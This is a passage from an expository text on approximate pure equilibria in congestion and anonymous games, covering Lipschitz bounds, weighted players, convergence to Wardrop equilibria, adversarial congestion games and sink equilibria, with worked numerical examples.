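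$$\text{cost}_i(s) \le \text{cost}_i(t_i, s_{-i}) + \varepsilon \quad\text{(additive)}, \qquad \text{cost}_i(s) \le \alpha\,\text{cost}_i(t_i, s_{-i}) \quad\text{(multiplicative)}.$$

An exact equilibrium has $\varepsilon = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$. The two measures can rank the same allocations differently, as three versions of the 55-player game show. In this game, the first resource costs $x$ at load $x$ and each of the other ten costs $100x$. In each version, we round the continuum's equilibrium loads and look at a player on one of the more heavily loaded of these ten resources.

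| Players | Her cost | Cost if she moved to the first resource | Gain | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 of weight 1 | 100 | 51 | 49 | 1.96 |
| 165 of weight 1 | 200 | 151 | 49 | 1.32 |
| 165 of weight 1/3 | 66.7 | 50.3 | 16.3 | 1.32 |

The last two rows describe the same game in different units. Dividing every weight by three divides every cost, and so the gain, by three, but leaves the factor unchanged. An additive error therefore means little unless we know the scale of the costs, and theorems about it usually assume that costs or payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A factor doesn't depend on units, but it doesn't help when costs can be zero. In the chase between a pursuer and an evader, someone can always cut a cost of 1 to 0, so no factor is large enough.

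### Players who barely affect each other

Rounding does little harm when one player's move hardly changes anyone else's costs. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2007) prove this in *Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games* for anonymous games, in which a player's payoff depends only on her own strategy and on how many others choose each strategy. Payoffs may differ completely between players and need not fall as a strategy becomes more crowded. One researcher might prefer a conference of 1,000 people to a workshop of 20, and the workshop to a conference of 200, while another has the opposite order.

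The theorem measures a player's influence with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a function can change. If $x$ and $y$ are two lists of how many other players choose each strategy, every payoff $u$ must satisfy

$$|u(x) - u(y)| \le \lambda \sum_j |x_j - y_j|.$$

The smallest such $\lambda$ is the game's Lipschitz constant. When one player switches, two of the counts change by 1, so nobody else's payoff changes by more than $2\lambda$. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved that a game with $s$ strategies always has a pure approximate equilibrium with additive error of order $s^2\lambda$. They conjectured that $s^2$ could be reduced to $s$.

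In *Lipschitz Games*, Azrieli and Shmaya (2011) confirmed the conjecture by rounding a fractional equilibrium. They bound the error by $2m\delta$, where $m$ is the number of strategies and $\delta$ is the largest change in any player's payoff when one opponent switches strategy.

1. Let each player divide herself among the strategies. Each part of her has the cost a whole player would have there, given the others' loads. (Unlike a haulage firm that splits its freight, she ignores how her parts slow each other.) An equilibrium exists by a fixed-point theorem, and in it each player uses only strategies that are best for her.
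2. Reduce the number of divided players without changing any load. If Ann and Ben both divide themselves between roads 1 and 2, we can shift Ann towards road 1 and Ben towards road 2 by equal amounts until one of them is whole. The same exchange works around any longer loop of players and strategies. By the Shapley–Folkman theorem, we can continue until at most $m-1$ players are divided.
3. Put each of these players entirely on one of the strategies she was using. For any player, the others' loads now differ from the fractional ones by no more than if $m$ opponents had switched, so the cost of each strategy changes by at most $m\delta$.
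4. A player's own strategy may now cost $m\delta$ more and an alternative $m\delta$ less, so she gains at most $2m\delta$ by moving.

The second step leaves at most $m-1$ divided players, which we can show by counting the links between each divided player and the strategies she uses. With $k$ divided players and no loops left, there are at most $k+m-1$ links. Each divided player has at least two, so $2k \le k+m-1$, which gives $k \le m-1$.

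Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads, and the delay on each road rises by $1/1000$ with every driver on it. Then $\delta = 1/1000$, and there is a pure allocation in which nobody can gain more than 0.004 by switching roads, even if the drivers also have personal preferences between the roads. In general, the error can't be much smaller than $\delta$. In the chase, for example, $\delta$ is 1 and someone can gain 1 in every allocation.

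Approximate equilibria of this kind are also easy to find when the number of strategies is fixed. There are then only about $n^s$ possible lists of loads, and Daskalakis and Papadimitriou show that a search takes time proportional to the length of the game's description. With two strategies, players can find an approximate equilibrium themselves through a best-reply process that takes on the order of $n \log n$ steps, which *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014) credits to Babichenko.

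If payoffs jump, as on a road that closes when it is full, $\delta$ is large and the theorem gives no useful bound. One remedy, used in *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* (2016), is to have each player follow her chosen strategy with probability close to 1 and otherwise pick another at random. Other players' expected payoffs then change smoothly, so the theorem applies to them. *The Lipschitz Constant of Perturbed Anonymous Games* (2020) proves that, with $n$ players and $k$ strategies, both the probability of picking another strategy and the remaining error can be as small as order $k n^{-1/3}$. The result is an approximate mixed equilibrium in which each player nearly always plays her chosen strategy.

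### When it matters who moves

Weighted congestion games aren't anonymous, because a heavy player's move changes the loads more than a light player's. Azrieli and Shmaya have a weaker bound that covers them. In any game with $n$ players and at most $m$ strategies each, there is a pure approximate equilibrium with error

$$\varepsilon = \delta\sqrt{8n\ln(2mn)}.$$

The proof starts from a mixed equilibrium and has each player draw a strategy from her equilibrium distribution. Each opponent has little influence, so a strategy's cost after the draw is usually close to its expected cost. For any given player and strategy, the probability that the two costs differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$ is less than $1/(nm)$. There are at most $nm$ such pairs, so in some draw every difference is at most $\varepsilon/2$. Each player's strategy in that draw has the lowest expected cost available to her, so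 she can gain at most $\varepsilon$ by moving.

In a weighted congestion game where costs rise at a bounded rate and each player has weight of order $1/n$, a player's influence $\delta$ on the cost per unit of weight is also of order $1/n$, so the error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Cubic costs can rule out an exact equilibrium for three players of weights 1, 2 and 1, but some pure allocation is nearly stable when many small players share the roads. This bound is small only when $n$ is large. With two strategies and $\delta = 1/n$, it is 0.26 for a thousand players and 0.011 for a million, compared with 0.004 and 0.000004 in an anonymous game.

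Some loss is unavoidable when payoffs depend on which players choose each action, not only on how many do. Azrieli and Shmaya describe a square grid of lights in which half the players each control a row and the other half each control a column. Each player has a switch that reverses every light in their line. Row players want their lights on, and column players want theirs off. One player's switch changes at most one light in anyone else's line. Yet for some starting patterns, whatever the row players do, more than a third of the columns have many more lights on than off or the reverse. The players controlling those columns can secure the highest payoff, and when they do, some row player does badly and would gain by using her switch. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and $\delta$ of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, such games have no pure equilibrium even with an error of $1/3$.

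Drawing from a mixed equilibrium can also fail in a game where rounding works. Suppose $2n+1$ people decide whether to eat at a restaurant, which is worth 1 to a diner if the number of other diners is within $0.477\sqrt{n}$ of $n$. Outside this range its value falls slowly to 0. Eating at home is worth about one half. Everyone tossing a coin is an equilibrium, because the number of other diners is in the range about half the time. But when $n$ is large, the restaurant almost always turns out to be worth nearly 1 or nearly 0, so either the people at home or the diners would gain about one half by switching. The allocation in which everyone eats at home is exactly stable.

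### From whole players to the continuum

These results start from a fractional or mixed equilibrium and find a nearly stable allocation of indivisible players. Cominetti and colleagues instead start from equilibria of indivisible players and ask what those equilibria approach as the players' weights shrink. They consider a sequence of weighted congestion games with continuous costs that never fall as the load rises. In this sequence, the number of players grows, the largest weight $w$ tends to zero, and the total weight of the players with each set of strategies approaches a limit.

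They prove that, for every sequence of Nash equilibria, pure or mixed, the expected loads then stay bounded, and the limit of any convergent subsequence is a Wardrop equilibrium of the continuum. Along such a subsequence, the actual loads converge to the same constants, even if players randomise. If costs rise strictly, only one set of Wardrop loads is possible, and the whole sequence converges to it. Players may have different weights, in which case the finite games may have only mixed equilibria.

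Randomness disappears because independent choices average out. With total weight $d$, the variance of the load on any resource is at most

$$\tfrac14\sum_i w_i^2 \le \tfrac14\,w d,$$

which tends to zero with $w$. A player's own weight adds at most $w$ to the load she faces, so that effect disappears as well. The condition for a Nash equilibrium then turns into Wardrop's condition.

If the slopes of the cost functions lie between two positive numbers and don't change too abruptly, the typical distance between the actual loads and the Wardrop loads is at most a constant times $\sqrt{w}$. This rate can't be improved for mixed equilibria in general, because the error is of exactly this order for the drivers who toss coins between two identical roads. Pure equilibria can converge faster. In the 55-player game, replacing each player with three of weight $1/3$ cuts the gap between the equilibrium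 and continuum loads on the first resource from 5 to $5/3$.

The constant grows without limit as the lowest slope approaches zero, and Cominetti and colleagues give an example in which the error does too. If a road's cost hardly changes with its load, a small difference in cost can correspond to a large difference in load. An allocation can then be close to stable, meaning no player can gain much by switching, while its loads are far from those of any equilibrium.

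Players can also be small in the sense that each has weight 1 but is rarely present. Suppose each of $n$ drivers travels with probability $d/n$. As $n$ grows, the number of drivers on each road approaches a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, rather than a constant. The mean of this distribution is a Wardrop load for adjusted costs. If $X$ is a Poisson number with mean $x$, the adjusted cost at load $x$ is the average of $c(1+X)$, because a driver who is present always adds 1 to the load. Cominetti and colleagues find this variation more realistic, and point to traffic counts from a road in Dublin that follow Poisson distributions closely.

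### Proportions in large and small groups

When costs depend on the mix of types, a player's influence depends on the size of the group she joins. If a resource has $n$ users and a share $p$ of them are red, one more red player raises the share by $(1-p)/(n+1)$ and one more blue player lowers it by $p/(n+1)$. Neither change exceeds $1/(n+1)$, so a newcomer to a group of 100 changes the share by less than one percentage point, while a newcomer who joins a single player can change it from 1 to $1/2$.

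The chase shows the effect on stability. Suppose two pubs each have $k$ red and $k$ blue residents who never leave. One more red player wants as small a share of blue company as possible, and one more blue player wants as large a share of red company as possible. When they are in the same pub, both shares are $1/2$, and the red player could lower hers to $k/(2k+1)$ by leaving. When they are in different pubs, the blue player's share is $k/(2k+1)$, and he could raise it to $1/2$ by following her. In each of the four allocations, someone can therefore gain

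$$\frac12 - \frac{k}{2k+1} = \frac{1}{4k+2}.$$

An exact equilibrium never exists, but the gain falls from $1/2$ in empty pubs to $1/6$ with one resident of each type and $1/402$ with a hundred of each.

The rounding argument extends to players of several types, because we can reduce the number of divided players within each type separately. With $q$ types and $m$ resources, at most $q(m-1)$ players remain divided. If every resource carries a load of at least $L$ in the fractional equilibrium, and costs vary smoothly with the shares, then after rounding a player can gain an amount of order $qm/L$ or less by switching. A large total population doesn't guarantee small gains if each resource has few players. For example, a thousand separate pairs of empty pubs, with one red player and one blue player for each pair, involve 2,000 people, and in every pair someone can still gain $1/2$.

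How close a rounded allocation gets to stable also depends on how smooth the preferences are. In the hard cases of Boehmer and Elkind, a blue player might approve of a group that is exactly $5/8$ red and disapprove of groups with nearby fractions. One arrival can then turn approval into disapproval, however large the group is.

The contest between unequal odd numbers of A and B players on two posts has smooth costs and can have large groups. If both types grow in a fixed ratio, the amount a player can gain by moving from a nearly even allocation falls roughly as one over the square of the number of players. With 301 players of one type and 101 of the other, this gain is about $1/81{,}000$, while each player of the larger type has a cost of about one half. There is still no exact equilibrium, but the nearly even allocations are stable if a player loses even a ten-thousandth of a unit by switching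 posts.

### Factors for weighted players

Papers on weighted congestion games with a few heavy players measure the error as a factor. In *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2020) study polynomial costs of degree $d$ with non-negative coefficients. They credit Caragiannis and Fanelli with the best guarantee, that a $d$-approximate equilibrium always exists. Earlier guarantees had factors of $d!$ and then $d+1$.

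To show how large the factor must sometimes be, they build another chase. The smallest version has a heavy player of weight 1, a light player of weight 0.3, two main roads, $a_0$ and $b_0$, and two side roads, $a_1$ and $b_1$. The heavy player chooses $\{a_0, a_1\}$ or $\{b_0, b_1\}$, and the light player chooses $\{a_0, b_1\}$ or $\{b_0, a_1\}$, so the two players always share exactly one road. The costs make the heavy player prefer to share a main road and the light player a side road.

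| Costs | Heavy player's unit cost when they share a side road | If she switched | Light player's unit cost when they share a main road | If he switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road $x$, side road $0.58x^2$ | 1.98 | 1.88 | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| Main road 1 from load 1, side road 0.618 from load 1.3, otherwise free | 1.618 | 1 | 1 | 0.618 |

With the quadratic costs, some player can always cut her cost by a factor of at least 1.053. With the step costs, the factor is the golden ratio, about 1.618. Christodoulou and colleagues get larger factors by adding more light players, each with a pair of side roads, so that the heavy player meets the light players either one at a time on many side roads or all together on one main road.

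| Costs | A pure equilibrium always exists with factor | Some games have none with a factor below |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | 1 | |
| Polynomial of degree 2 | 2 | 1.054 |
| Polynomial of degree 3 | 3 | 1.107 |
| Polynomial of degree 4 | 4 | 1.153 |
| Polynomial of large degree $d$ | $d$ | $\sqrt{d}/(2\ln d)$ |
| Any costs that never fall with load, $n$ players | $n$ | about $n/\ln n$ |

With $n$ players, any allocation that minimises the sum of the players' unit costs is an $n$-approximate equilibrium. When a player moves, costs rise only on the resources she joins, and her new unit cost includes those costs. No other player's unit cost can then rise by more than her new unit cost, and the total rise for the other $n-1$ players is at most $n-1$ times that amount. A move that cut her own cost by more than a factor of $n$ would therefore lower the sum, which is impossible at a minimum. So two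 players never need a factor above 2, which is why Christodoulou and colleagues need more and more players to make the factor grow with $d$.

The gap between $d$ and $\sqrt{d}/\ln d$ is wide. Christodoulou and colleagues observe that every known guarantee relies on a potential or an approximate potential, and suggest that closing the gap may require a different method. Much of the other work concerns computation. Christodoulou and colleagues report that polynomial-time algorithms are known only for much larger factors, of order $d^{O(d)}$. *$\frac{\rho}{1-\epsilon}$-approximate pure Nash equilibria algorithms for weighted congestion games and their runtimes* (2022) studies further algorithms for polynomial costs.

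Deciding whether a particular game has an equilibrium can remain hard even when a larger error is allowed. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that if any game with costs of degree $d \ge 2$ lacks an $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium, then deciding whether a given game has one is NP-complete. They connect the unstable game to a second game whose players simulate a logic circuit. If the circuit outputs "true", its output player occupies every resource of the unstable game, and the players there move to a safe alternative. Otherwise, they keep switching strategies. The combined game therefore has an approximate equilibrium exactly when some input makes the circuit output "true".

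### An adversary who attacks the fullest resource

In one family of games without a guaranteed equilibrium, the smallest sufficient factor is known exactly. *Multi-Leader Congestion Games with an Adversary* (Harks, Henle and colleagues, 2021) starts from a singleton game in which every player can use every resource and each cost is a multiple of the load. An adversary then splits a budget $B$ equally among the resources with the highest load, and the amount spent on a resource is added to the cost of each player using it. The adversary could be a saboteur, or an inspector looking for fare dodgers.

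In the example, $B = 6$ and five players choose among three resources that cost 0, $2x$ and $5x$ at load $x$. In any equilibrium, lower-cost resources would need at least as many users as higher-cost ones, which leaves five possible sets of loads.

| Loads | Improving move | Mover's cost | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0 | first to second | 6 to 2 | 3 |
| 4, 1, 0 | first to second | 6 to 4 | 1.5 |
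| 3, 2, 0 | first to third | 6 to 5 | 1.2 |
| 3, 1, 1 | third to second | 5 to 4 | 1.25 |
| 2, 2, 1 | second to first | 7 to 6 | 1.17 |

The adversary gives the free resource a high cost when it is the fullest, but once players spread out, the adversary's attack is also spread across resources. In the last row's allocation, no player can cut her cost by more than a factor of $7/6$, which makes it the closest to stable.

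Harks and colleagues prove that every such game has an approximate equilibrium with factor $K \approx 1.1974$, the solution of $x^3 = x^2/2 + 1$, and that some game has none with a smaller factor. Their algorithm adds players one at a time, as Milchtaich's proof does. After each arrival, players move only if they can cut their costs by more than a factor of $K$, and those with the highest costs move first. They show that these moves end in polynomial time. Games with at most four players or at most two resources always have an exact equilibrium. They can also compute the smallest factor that works for any given game.

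No fixed additive guarantee $\varepsilon$ can hold for every game, because multiplying every resource's cost and the adversary's budget by 1,000 also multiplies each gain in the table by 1,000.

### Play without an exact equilibrium

One common way to describe what players do in a game with no pure equilibrium is a mixed equilibrium, which Nash's theorem guarantees. In large games, mixed equilibria may also be fairly efficient. Wu, Möhring and colleagues (2021) prove in *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games* that if all costs are polynomials of the same degree, the expected total cost of every mixed equilibrium approaches the lowest possible total as demand grows and the largest player's share of that demand shrinks.

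The other description, the sink equilibrium, is based on players' moves. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta introduced it in 2005. It uses a graph with an arrow from each allocation to every allocation that one player can reach by a best reply that lowers her cost. A sink equilibrium is a set of allocations in which the arrows lead from each one to every other, directly or in steps, and no arrow leads out. Every finite game has at least one, and a pure equilibrium is a sink with a single member. If the players who want to move do so in a random order, they eventually reach a sink with probability one.

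In the game where three A players and one B player label two posts, the sink contains 12 of the 16 allocations. It excludes those with an empty post and those in which the B player is alone.

The sink and the mixed equilibrium can predict different behaviour. In Rosenthal's game with two dispatchers, the only sink consists of four of the six allocations, and the players' moves cycle through these four in a fixed order. Player 2 therefore sends both vehicles by the right road half the time. In the mixed equilibrium, she sends both by the right road with probability one third and otherwise sends one by each road, while player 1 picks each road with probability one half. Player 2's average cost is 13 in both cases, but player 1's is 6.25 in the cycle and about 6.33 in the mixed equilibrium.
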